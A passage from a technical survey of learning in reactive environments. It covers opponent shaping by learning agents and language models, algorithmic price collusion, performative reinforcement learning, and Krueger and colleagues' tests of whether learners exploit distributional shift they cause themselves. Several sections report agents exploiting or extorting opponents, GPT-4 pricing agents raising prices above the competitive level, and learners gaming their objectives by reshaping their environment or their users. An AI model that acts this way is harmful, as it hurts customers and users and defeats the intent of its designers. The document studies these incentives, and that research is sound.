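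The last term is new. Its first factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how much our agent gains when the other's policy changes. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how our policy changes the direction in which the other agent learns. The full slope would have one more term, because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues leave it out to focus on influencing the other agent's learning.

If neither player remembers the previous round, the new term is zero in the prisoner's dilemma. The other agent's reward is V₂ = −2 − y + 2x, and its slope with respect to y is −1 whatever x is. The other agent therefore learns to defect however often our agent cooperates, and our agent cannot influence what it learns.

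Now suppose our agent reacts. It cooperates with probability r if the other cooperated in the last round, and otherwise it defects. The other agent still cooperates with probability y every time. Our agent then cooperates in a share ry of all rounds, and the long-run average rewards are

V₁ = −2 − ry + 2y

V₂ = −2 − y + 2ry

A naive learner finds that the slope of V₁ with respect to r is −y, so it returns fewer and fewer favours. But the other agent's slope is 2r − 1, so it will learn to cooperate more if r is above one half. LOLA takes this into account. Here ∇₂V₁ is 2 − r and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 2, so the total slope with respect to r is

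−y + 2η(2 − r)

With r = 0.4, y = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the naive slope is −0.5 and the LOLA slope is +1.1. The LOLA agent therefore raises r, and once r passes 0.5, the other agent starts learning to cooperate.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times. In one version the agents calculated the gradients exactly, and in the other they estimated the gradients from rounds of play.

| Pair | Rate of tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
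|---|---|---|
| Naive learners, exact slopes | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA learners, exact slopes | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive learners, estimated slopes | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA learners, estimated slopes | 66.4% | −1.17 |

LOLA also helped in *matching pennies*, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random. Naive learners with exact gradients never settled there, while LOLA learners did 98.8% of the time.

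The basic method requires the other agent's parameters, which a real competitor would not reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried estimating them from the opponent's behaviour in a harder game, where two agents collect coins in a small grid world. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them.

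### Influence that lasts

LOLA looks only one update ahead, but an agent may have to accept low reward for a long time before the other agent changes its behavior. Kim and colleagues address this with *active Markov games*, which add a learning rule for each agent to the definition of a Markov game. An agent's actions then affect the other agents' future policies as well as the next state.

Each agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, which Kim and colleagues write as ρ. This depends only on the policies that the agents eventually settle into, and these may repeat in a cycle. The joint behaviour is an *active equilibrium* if no agent can raise its average reward by changing its starting policy or its learning rule:

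ρ₁(θ₁*, θ₂*, U₁*, U₂*) ≥ ρ₁(θ₁, θ₂*, U₁, U₂*) for every θ₁ and U₁

and likewise for the second agent. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The two concepts differ in what stays fixed during the test. In a Nash equilibrium it is the other agent's policy. In an active equilibrium it is the other agent's starting policy and the way it learns, so its later policies can change in response to ours. Kim and colleagues show that a Nash equilibrium in fixed policies is the special case where the agents have settled on one policy each.

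FURTHER, a practical algorithm, was tested in a game where two agents earn rewards only if they choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, the FURTHER agent gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the rewards are reversed. The other agent was a simple learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earned nothing for a while, but the other agent eventually learned to choose Bach too. A rival method, LILI, also models how the other agent learns but discounts later rewards, and it often ended up choosing Stravinsky.

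Suppose the wait takes W rounds. Settling for Stravinsky at once earns 1/(1 − γ), and waiting earns 2γᵂ/(1 − γ). Waiting is worthwhile for at most 6 rounds when γ is 0.9 and at most 68 when γ is 0.99. An agent that maximises its average reward would wait for any finite time, but a real deployment ends at some point, and waiting earns more in total only if the deployment lasts more than 2W rounds. Kim and colleagues found that raising γ made LILI's learning unstable, so it is not an easy remedy for LILI.

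FURTHER has to infer the other agent's policy and learning rule from the actions it observes. In simulated sumo matches between two ant-shaped robots, it beat LILI 60.6% of the time and a method that ignores the opponent's learning 63.9% of the time. For practical reasons, it searches for the best fixed policy for the agent it trains instead of the best learning rule.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* that active equilibria are preferable to Nash equilibria. In the concert game, the agents can alternate between Bach and Stravinsky for an average payoff of 1.5 each. A fixed choice always favours one of them, and independent random choices average only two thirds each. Kim and colleagues also claim that tit-for-tat is an active equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where the only Nash equilibrium is constant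 defection.

That claim is false if rewards are counted over the actual rounds, because a player who defects in the last round gains 1 and can't be punished. Tit-for-tat is stable if rewards are averaged over unlimited time, as the definition of ρ requires. But in an endless game, tit-for-tat is already a Nash equilibrium if strategies may depend on past moves. Tit-for-tat's advantage in this example comes from comparing strategies that can react to past moves with strategies that can't. Active equilibria are more useful when the other agent has a learning algorithm that our agent can influence.

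### Language models as players

LOLA requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large language model. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses trial and error instead. *Opponent shaping* means choosing behaviour for its effect on how other learners will update. In this method, one language model, the shaper, plays five episodes of 20 rounds against another. The opponent updates its parameters after every episode, but the shaper updates only after all five, to maximise its total reward. The shaper can therefore learn which moves change the opponent in ways that increase that reward. Its prompt contains the last moves and a running count of all earlier outcomes, so it can track how the opponent's behaviour has shifted.

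Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single token. Two copies trained independently on the iterated prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, like the naive learners of Foerster and colleagues. Shapers steered their opponents into exploitable positions in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and the game of chicken. In two games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, shaping made both players better off.

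A language model can also adapt without changing its parameters, by reading the record of the game so far. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, the family that includes language models, against many different partners. The models learned to infer within an episode whom they were playing and to choose the best reply. This made them vulnerable to *extortion*, in which one player cooperates just enough that the other does best by cooperating and accepting a smaller share.

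In the earlier example, our agent can extort the other by setting r to 0.6. The other agent's slope is then +0.2, so it learns to cooperate every time. Our agent averages −0.6 and the other −1.8, whereas both would get −1 if r were 1. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, both sides had a reason to shape each other in this way, and the mutual pressure led them to cooperate. Unlike LOLA agents, neither side needed a built-in model of how the other learns.

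Lin and colleagues instead let the players read each other's programs. A language model reads the opponent's source code, writes a program that plays the best reply, and revises it based on the results. The players can then respond to each other's policies without having to infer them from actions. In theory, this allows cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a program can cooperate on condition that the other's code will do the same. They tested the method on simple coordination games and a grid world in which agents collect food together. In both, the players' interests conflict less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

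### When shaping exploits or destabilises

Garcia Segura and colleagues showed that shaping can be used to exploit opponents, but exploited opponents are not always worse off than they would have been without a shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Foerster and colleagues, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. That was still better than the −1.99 the naive learner got against another naive learner. In matching pennies, by contrast, one player's gain is always the other's loss.

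When both agents used LOLA, each averaged −1.04. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA and tries to influence how that opponent shapes its learning. Against a LOLA agent it averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 it would have averaged with ordinary LOLA. Agents in this game therefore had no incentive to enter an arms race, at least among gradient-based methods. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searches more widely could exploit LOLA.

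The outcome is worse in some other games. LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. LOLA agents can then move away from a stable solution that naive learners would have kept.

For example, suppose two farms pump amounts x and y from a shared well. Each farm earns 2 per unit it pumps, and each bears a cost equal to the square of the total:

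V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²

V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. If each pumps half a unit, both make zero profit. At that point, a LOLA farm calculates that pumping more would lead a naive neighbour to pump less, so it pumps more. When both farms use LOLA, each wrongly expects the other to pump less, and both increase their amounts. With η = 0.1, they settle at a total of 1.25 units, and each loses about 0.31.

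Several methods try to fix this. *LOQA* (2024) describes two. SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees, and COLA removes the mismatch between how each agent assumes the other learns and how it actually learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents a third variation on LOLA, and credits the original with showing that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate if they have the right learning rule. These methods make shaping more stable, but a stable outcome can still be unfair, such as one in which one agent extorts the other.

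### Pricing algorithms

In the earlier example of two shops, minimising policy regret led to high prices and minimising ordinary regret led to low ones. High prices benefit the shops at their customers' expense, so economists have asked whether pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which *Q-learning* set each firm's prices. This algorithm estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and adjusts its estimates after every round. Each situation was defined by the price that each firm had charged in the previous round. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations, so each algorithm had 3,375 estimates to learn.

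They measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit of firms that compete in a single round and 100% is the profit of firms that set prices jointly, as a monopolist would. The algorithms usually scored between 70% and 90%. If each firm earned 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, those scores would mean a profit of 135 to 145.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms had learned to deter price cuts by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single round. High profits alone couldn't establish this, since the algorithms might have failed to discover that undercutting the rival would earn more. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and prices then climbed back to their earlier level over several rounds. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. The behavior resembles tit-for-tat, although neither algorithm modeled how the other learns, which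 places both in the "ignore" category of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues.

Each algorithm's estimates still reflected the rival's retaliation, because the state included the previous round's prices. The algorithm therefore treated a price war as an ordinary consequence of a low price. But memory of the last round can't be the whole explanation, since the naive gradient learners in the prisoner's dilemma had it too and defected. The details of the algorithm must also matter.

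Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found direct evidence of this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*. Their algorithms often arrived at high prices when they learned only from the price they had just charged, but at prices much closer to the competitive level when they also calculated what they would have earned at other prices.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that such simulations are no immediate reason for alarm. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If a shop changed its prices every hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, and demand and costs would change in that time. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but it would need a good model of its rivals' algorithms, which are also learning.

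In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. After apparent adoption, profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were only two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software, but did not rise if only one did.

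Better demand forecasts do not easily explain that pattern, because they should also have helped a station without competitors. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit slow learning. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software. It may have followed its designers' rules, and two stations with the same supplier may have had similar rules. The study is therefore better evidence that the software weakened competition than that two algorithms learned to respond to each other.

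Agents based on language models may not need long training to reach high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked agents based on GPT-4 to set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents received past prices and profits and their own earlier notes, and nobody retrained the model between rounds. Within a few hundred rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price. No version of the instructions told the agents to collude, but small differences in wording changed how high prices went. In their notes, the agents often gave the risk of a price war as a reason not to undercut their rival.

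## Retraining in an environment that responds to the policy

LOLA and FURTHER need a model of how the other agent learns, but the operator of a recommender may not know who is responding to its system or how. *Performative reinforcement learning* models only the resulting environment, which has dynamics P_π and rewards r_π when the operator deploys policy π. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) proposed this framework for systems such as recommenders and self-driving cars, which change how users, pedestrians and other drivers behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) contrasts this framework with the usual theory of nonstationary reinforcement learning, which assumes that the amount of change is limited and that the policy doesn't cause it.

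The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that alter what they predict. For example, a bank that charges a risky-looking applicant a high interest rate makes default more likely. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a model that is optimal for the data that results from using it.

### Stable and optimal policies

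Let M(π) be the environment that results from deploying π, and let V(π, M(π′)) be the expected return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A *performatively stable* policy π_S and a *performatively optimal* policy π_O satisfy

π_S ∈ argmax_π V(π, M(π_S))

π_O ∈ argmax_π V(π, M(π))

The formula for π_S evaluates every policy in the environment that π_S produces, whereas the formula for π_O evaluates each policy in the environment that policy would itself produce.

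Suppose a company's delivery robots can cross a park on an unpaved path (route A) or go round by road (route B). A road trip always pays 0.4. A path trip pays 1 when the ground is firm, but the robots churn it up. If they take the path on a share p of their trips, the ground settles into a condition where each path trip pays 1 − p. The average reward per trip is then

J(p) = p(1 − p) + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p − p²

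| Share of trips on the path | A path trip pays | Average reward | Best choice if the ground stayed as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | Always the path |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | Always the path |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Either route |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Always the road |

The stable share is 0.6, because the routes pay the same only at that share. The optimal share is 0.3. At the stable share, the company earns exactly as much as it would without the path.

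Plain retraining reaches neither share. Suppose the company deploys a policy, waits for the ground to settle, measures the reward on both routes and switches to the better one. If no robot has been using the path, its reward is 1, so the new policy sends every robot across the park. The path's reward then falls to 0, so the next policy sends every robot back to the road. The share alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with an average reward of 0.2.

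### Smoothing the response

The flipping occurs because the best reply to fixed rewards is all or nothing, however small the difference between the routes. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty for concentrated behaviour, a form of *regularisation*. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. After each deployment, the learner finds the d that maximises

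Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

among those that are possible under the current dynamics. A larger λ spreads the agent's behaviour more evenly.

In the park, treating each trip as a separate decision, this rule turns a current share p into a new share of

0.5 + (0.6 − p) / (2λ)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the share goes from 1 to 0.3, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.5625, and settles at about 0.53. With λ = 0.4, it still flips between 0 and 1. Retraining settles from any start only if λ is above 0.5. The penalty also moves the resting point away from 0.6, towards an even split. That raises the average reward to 0.44, but only because the optimum happens to lie in the same direction.

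The general guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly. For any two occupancy measures d and d′,

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖

where ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and the dynamics are to the policy. Mandal and colleagues prove that with S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the regularised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

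If λ is twice this threshold and γ is 0.9, about 30 retrainings bring d within 0.01 of the stable solution. But with ten states and both sensitivities at 0.01, the threshold is about 2 million, and a penalty that strong would far outweigh rewards between 0 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller penalties can work in practice.

Retraining also converges if the learner takes only a small step towards a better policy after each deployment, but this requires stricter limits on sensitivity. Mandal and Radanović extended the theory to environments with very many states, where the rewards and dynamics are linear functions of a smaller set of known features. Their theorem requires a large λ and also requires the sensitivity of the dynamics to stay below a limit that doesn't depend on λ.

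### Tests in a shared grid world

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where several agents steer one figure from a start to a goal. The learner proposes a direction at each step. The other agents, called followers, can overrule it by majority vote, but each one that intervenes receives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty is 0.01 for ordinary cells, 0.02 for slightly worse ones, and 0.5 for dangerous ones. Each follower plans on a randomly altered copy of the grid, so it may disagree with the learner about which cells are dangerous. After every deployment, the followers adjust to the learner's new policy, which changes the learner's environment. A parameter β sets how strongly they favor the actions that look best to them.

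The experiments ran for 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.9. With λ = 1, retraining did not converge when the followers reacted very sharply (β = 200). With β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the learner updated in steps instead, it converged with step sizes up to about 1/λ and diverged with large ones. In further runs, the learner estimated its environment from sampled trajectories, and more trajectories brought it closer to the stable solution across 20 random seeds.

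These tests support the theory's account of what makes retraining settle. Mandal and colleagues measured how much behaviour changed between rounds and how far each policy fell short of the best one for the current environment. A stable policy does well on both measures even if another policy would have produced a much better environment, so the tests don't show how good the resulting policies are.

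Retraining can converge in a similar way outside reinforcement learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a result for generative models trained on their own output, where retraining converges if a small enough share of the training data comes from earlier models.

### Environments that respond slowly

So far the company has waited for the path's condition to settle before measuring it. Suppose the condition closes only a fifth of the remaining gap to its new level each week. If the company cuts the share of path trips from 1 to 0.3, the reward for a path trip will eventually be 0.7, but it will be only 0.14 after one week and about 0.62 after ten.

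Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this lag by letting each round's environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. They write ε for the strength of the dependence on the previous environment and ι for the dependence on the policy. If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps one policy in place, the environment settles. They compare three procedures:

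- *Repeated retraining* updates the policy every round.
- *Delayed repeated retraining* keeps each policy for k rounds and then retrains on data from the last of them.
- *Mixed delayed repeated retraining* also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with more from the later rounds.

The operator has to wait longer between retrainings when the environment responds more slowly. To reduce the remaining error to 1% of its original size, the required k is ln(100)/ln(1/ε), which is 7 rounds if ε is 0.5 and 44 if ε is 0.9. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.9 and a target error of 0.01, the bounds allow about 159 retrainings if the operator retrains every round. Waiting 44 rounds each time reduces computation because 8 retrainings are enough, but it may take longer overall because those 8 retrainings take 352 rounds.

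The theory also allows weaker regularisation if the learner waits between retrainings, when the environment responds only weakly to the current policy. This is a comparison of the guarantees that Rank and colleagues could prove, and some environments behave differently. In the park, weekly retraining converges for any λ above about 0.06, because the ground changes too slowly to follow each swing in the policy. If the company waits for the ground to stop changing before each retraining, λ must again be above 0.5.

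Mixing data from several rounds helps when data are scarce. If k is 3 and each batch is 10% larger than the one before, the last batch makes up 37% of the total, so the operator needs about 37% as much data per round as with delayed retraining. The older data are slightly out of date, but the difference is small when the environment responds slowly.

Rank and colleagues compared the procedures in a version of the grid world where a second agent overrides some of the learner's moves. In each round, this agent combined its previous policy with a new response, which had a weight of either 0.5 or 0.15. The mixed procedure settled fastest at both weights in 20 trials with k = 3. It used more data per retraining than the others, which probably explains much of its advantage. The experiment measured the distance from each run's own final behaviour, so it too gives little indication of how much reward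 that behaviour earned.

### Reaching the optimal policy

To find the optimal share, the company has to measure how its policy changes the path. It could deploy a share of 0.55, wait for the path's condition to stabilize, and then repeat this with 0.65. The average rewards would be 0.4275 and 0.3675, so the slope between them is −0.6, and the company should use the path less. Data from a share of 0.6 alone would only show that both routes give a reward of 0.4.

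*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang) turns this idea into an algorithm for environments with many states. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then measures each version's return in the environment that version produces. It averages the differences in return over many directions and moves the policy a little towards the action with the steepest estimated improvement in each state.

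They prove that this reaches a policy within any chosen distance of the best regularised return, under four conditions:

- The dynamics and rewards respond to the policy with limited sensitivity.
- The rate of that response also changes smoothly.
- Every policy visits every state at least a minimum share of the time.
- The regulariser, here a bonus for random behaviour, is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

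Without the last condition, the return may have flat points that are not optimal, and the algorithm could stop at one. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted shortfall in return, so making ε ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many evaluations.

Their experiment used five states and four actions, and the reward for an action was the probability with which the policy chose it. Retraining and Chen and Huang's algorithm both began with a policy that chose all four actions equally often. Every action then gave a reward of 0.25, so retraining found no improvement and kept the initial policy for all 401 rounds, although always taking the same action would have given a reward of 1 per step. Chen and Huang's algorithm found better policies.

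Retraining can even undo such an improvement. With the randomness bonus of 0.5, a learner that always took the first action would, over successive updates, take it 71% of the time, then 53%, then 41%, moving back toward choosing every action equally often. Each update is the best response to the current rewards, but it lowers the reward for the action the learner uses most.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem, however, because this environment violates the fourth condition. In Chen and Huang's formula, the regulariser contributes at most 2 to a quantity that must not be negative, while the response of the rewards subtracts at least 80,000. The algorithm worked anyway, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

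The time required is a bigger obstacle. The experiment needed about 800,000 policy evaluations, which a computer can calculate. If each one required a real deployment and a week for the environment to respond, they would take over 15,000 years. An operator could use this method to adjust a single number, such as the share of path trips, but would need a good simulator of the environment's response to adjust a policy with thousands of parameters.

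### Mixtures of policies

The assumption that the environment responds smoothly to the policy is a strong one. Suppose the path never gets muddy, but a park keeper reads the company's plan each morning and closes the path if the plan sends 60% or more of the robots across the park. Each path trip earns a reward of 1 when the path is open and 0 when it is closed. If the plan sends fewer than 60%, the company would want to send every robot across the park, and if it sends 60% or more, the company would want to send none, so no single policy is stable.

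A random mixture of policies can be nearly stable. Suppose that each day the company plans a share of 60% with probability 0.6 and 59% with probability 0.4. The path is then open on 40% of days, so a robot that always tried the path would average 0.4, the same as on the road. The mixture averages 0.3976, which is 0.0024 less. Using 59.9% instead of 59% reduces the shortfall to 0.00024.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how far this approach extends. Farina and Perdomo had shown that in performative prediction, mixtures can achieve stability however abruptly the environment responds. Mandal shows that in reinforcement learning the answer depends on which alternatives the mixture has to withstand. For a mixture μ, with π drawn from it at the start of each episode, the *global* gap is

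max_π′ E[V(π′, M(π))] − E[V(π, M(π))]

It measures how much the best alternative policy π′ would gain if the environments stayed as the mixture made them. The *local* gap estimates this gain by adding up the benefits of changing the action in one state at a time, weighted by how often the deployed policy visits each state. It therefore ignores that a different policy would reach different states.

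Mandal proves that the local gap can be made as small as desired in any environment, even one that responds abruptly. The method is a version of *Hedge*, an algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's estimated return. The learner deploys a series of policies and then uses an equal mixture of them. For an environment with ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a highest possible return of 10, the bound guarantees a local gap of at most 1 after about 69,000 deployments.

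Many real systems cannot meet the method's requirements. To estimate returns from samples, the learner must be able to start new trials from any state it chooses in the environment it has just produced. The environment must also respond to the policy drawn for each episode. The park keeper can respond every morning, but muddy ground cannot, because it takes more than a night to recover.

### The survival chain

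Mandal's counterexample shows that a mixture can be locally stable while an alternative policy would do much better. An agent must get through a chain of stages to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. At each stage it chooses between two actions. The environment has two versions. In version A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 sometimes ends the run with no reward. In version B, action 2 is the safe one. The environment responds to the deployed policy by taking the version in which that policy is less likely to get through the stages.

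In an example with ten stages, the unsafe action has a 20% chance of failure. An agent that chooses action 1 more often gets version B, and one that chooses action 2 more often gets version A. The agent does best by choosing the two actions about equally often, which gives it a 90% chance of surviving each stage and a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of surviving all ten.

Consider an equal mixture of two policies, one very slightly more likely to choose action 1 and the other very slightly more likely to choose action 2. Each version occurs half the time, so at any one stage each action is safe 90% of the time on average. Changing the action at one stage therefore gains almost nothing, and the local gap approaches zero as each policy gets closer to choosing the two actions equally often.

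Changing all ten stages together greatly improves survival. A policy that always takes action 1 survives with certainty in version A and with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 11% in version B, for an average of 55%. If the mixture produced one version more often than the other, always taking the action safe in that version would do better. Every mixture therefore falls at least 20 percentage points short of some fixed alternative. Mandal acknowledges that an AI model, Fable 5, generated the example, though its proof is short enough to check by hand.

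The alternative policy does well only because the comparison holds the environments fixed. If the agent switched to always taking action 1, it would face version B every time and survive in only 11% of runs. The counterexample shows that global stability can be impossible, but it doesn't give the agent a better policy to deploy.

### When the dynamics can change only a little

Global stability is partly recoverable if the policy has limited influence on the dynamics. Mandal assumes that for every policy, state and action, the transition probabilities differ from some fixed reference by a total of at most ε_P. Within that range they can jump abruptly, and the rewards can change in any way at all. A different version of Hedge then brings the global gap down to a floor of

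γε_P / (1 − γ)³

This bound can be large. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, while the highest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. With γ = 0.5 and the same ε_P, the bound is 0.04 and the highest possible return is 2.

Mandal also argues that some error is unavoidable and proves a lower bound of γε_P / (8(1 − γ)), or about 0.011 in the example with γ = 0.9. But this bound applies only to learners with a limited number of trajectories, at most 8,333 in a problem with 20 actions. With unlimited data, the proof gives only a much smaller lower bound, proportional to ε_P². It is therefore still uncertain how much error must remain.

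### Whether stability is worth having

The main practical advantage of a stable policy is that retraining would return the same policy, as Perdomo and colleagues note of stable models. The operator can stop updating the system, and the people and businesses around it can plan for how it behaves. If an optimal policy is not stable, the operator has to protect it from routine updates. For example, when 30% of trips use the park path, the logged reward is 0.7 for path trips and 0.4 for road trips. An engineer or automatic retraining job acting on those numbers would send more robots across the park and ruin the path.

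With the stable policy, the operator may not notice that a better outcome is possible. At a share of 60%, both routes give the same reward, and the logs contain no evidence that using the path less would raise the average by almost a quarter. The same problem kept retraining at equal choice in Chen and Huang's experiment. The operator can find the better outcome only by deliberately trying other policies long enough for the environment to respond.

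This matters less when the environment responds weakly to the policy. If constant use lowered the reward for a path trip only from 1 to 0.7, always taking the path would be both stable and optimal. Mandal and colleagues prove more generally that, with a suitable λ, the loss from using the stable solution instead of the optimal one approaches zero as the environment's sensitivity to the policy approaches zero. An operator whose policy has little effect on the environment can therefore retrain as usual and lose little.

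When a policy strongly influences its environment, the optimal policy gets more reward by exploiting that influence. For the park path, that means sparing the ground, and few people would object. Exploiting influence can be more troubling in other cases, as Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin suggests. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction pushes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model sets θ to 0.25, so it predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest squared error sets θ to one third, so it predicts 83% and heads comes up only 77% of the time. Exaggerating reduces its error because it pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the outcome more predictable. If the coin were a borrower's chance of default, the optimal model would overstate the risk and make default more likely, which raises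 the question of whether a system should exploit its influence over people at all. A bank that wanted honest forecasts would have reason to prefer the stable model, despite its slightly larger error.

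## Tests of whether a learner exploits the change it causes

A designer who doesn't want a system to exploit its influence over people might train it to maximise only its immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from its effects on the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, presented what they describe as the first published tests of whether this works. They found that a change in the training procedure can make this approach fail, even if the reward stays the same.

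Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. Some of these changes are welcome. A program that predicts collisions and warns drivers changes its own data when they brake in time and avoid the predicted accidents. But a news recommender can improve its accuracy by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict, which Krueger and colleagues regard as cheating.

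An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive is hidden if the recommender learns only from its accuracy on the current reader. The recommender may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive those readers away. Good behaviour in a complicated system is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues made their two "unit tests" so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

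### A bad guess that pays off later

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at each step, y₁ and y₂, each with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden switch is on and 0 when it is off. If the learner's current guess for y₂ is above 0.5, the switch is off at the next step. Otherwise it is on.

The best guess for the current step is always zero for both numbers. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for y₂ raises its error on y₂ to 1.25 but has no error on y₁, so its total is 1.25. This guess lowers the total error whenever σ² is more than 0.25. A learner passes the test if its guess for y₂ stays near zero.

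### A prisoner's dilemma against the past

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero. The agent should then always defect, even though always defecting earns −0.5 per round and always cooperating earns 0. The agent passes the test if it defects, because cooperating would mean giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

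### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues first trained learners on their own, using gradient descent in the prediction test and, in the dilemma, REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After every *interval* of T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In both tests, it ranked learners by their result on the last step of the interval. Training each learner is the *inner loop*, and selecting among learners is the *outer loop*.

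| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent or REINFORCE alone | Passed both tests almost every time |
| Population-based training | Often failed both tests with large populations, and more often with short intervals |
| REINFORCE as both inner and outer loop | Failed the dilemma only when the interval was longer than one step |
| Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop | Failed the dilemma in 10 of 30 runs from a special starting point |

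The dilemma's rewards explain why selection has this effect. If an agent cooperates with probability p now and cooperated with probability q in the previous round, its expected reward is

q − p/2 − 1/2

REINFORCE with γ = 0 treats q as fixed, so raising p always lowers the reward and the agent learns to defect. The outer loop compares agents that have followed roughly the same policy for some time, so q is close to p for each of them and the expected reward is about (p − 1)/2. This rises with p, so the outer loop selects agents that cooperate. The performatively stable policy (defecting) therefore differs from the performatively optimal one (cooperating).

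The prediction test works the same way. Random variation in the data pushes some learners' guesses for y₂ above 0.5. Gradient descent eventually pulls these guesses back towards zero, but until then those learners have a lower total error, so the outer loop copies them. In a larger population, more learners make guesses above 0.5.

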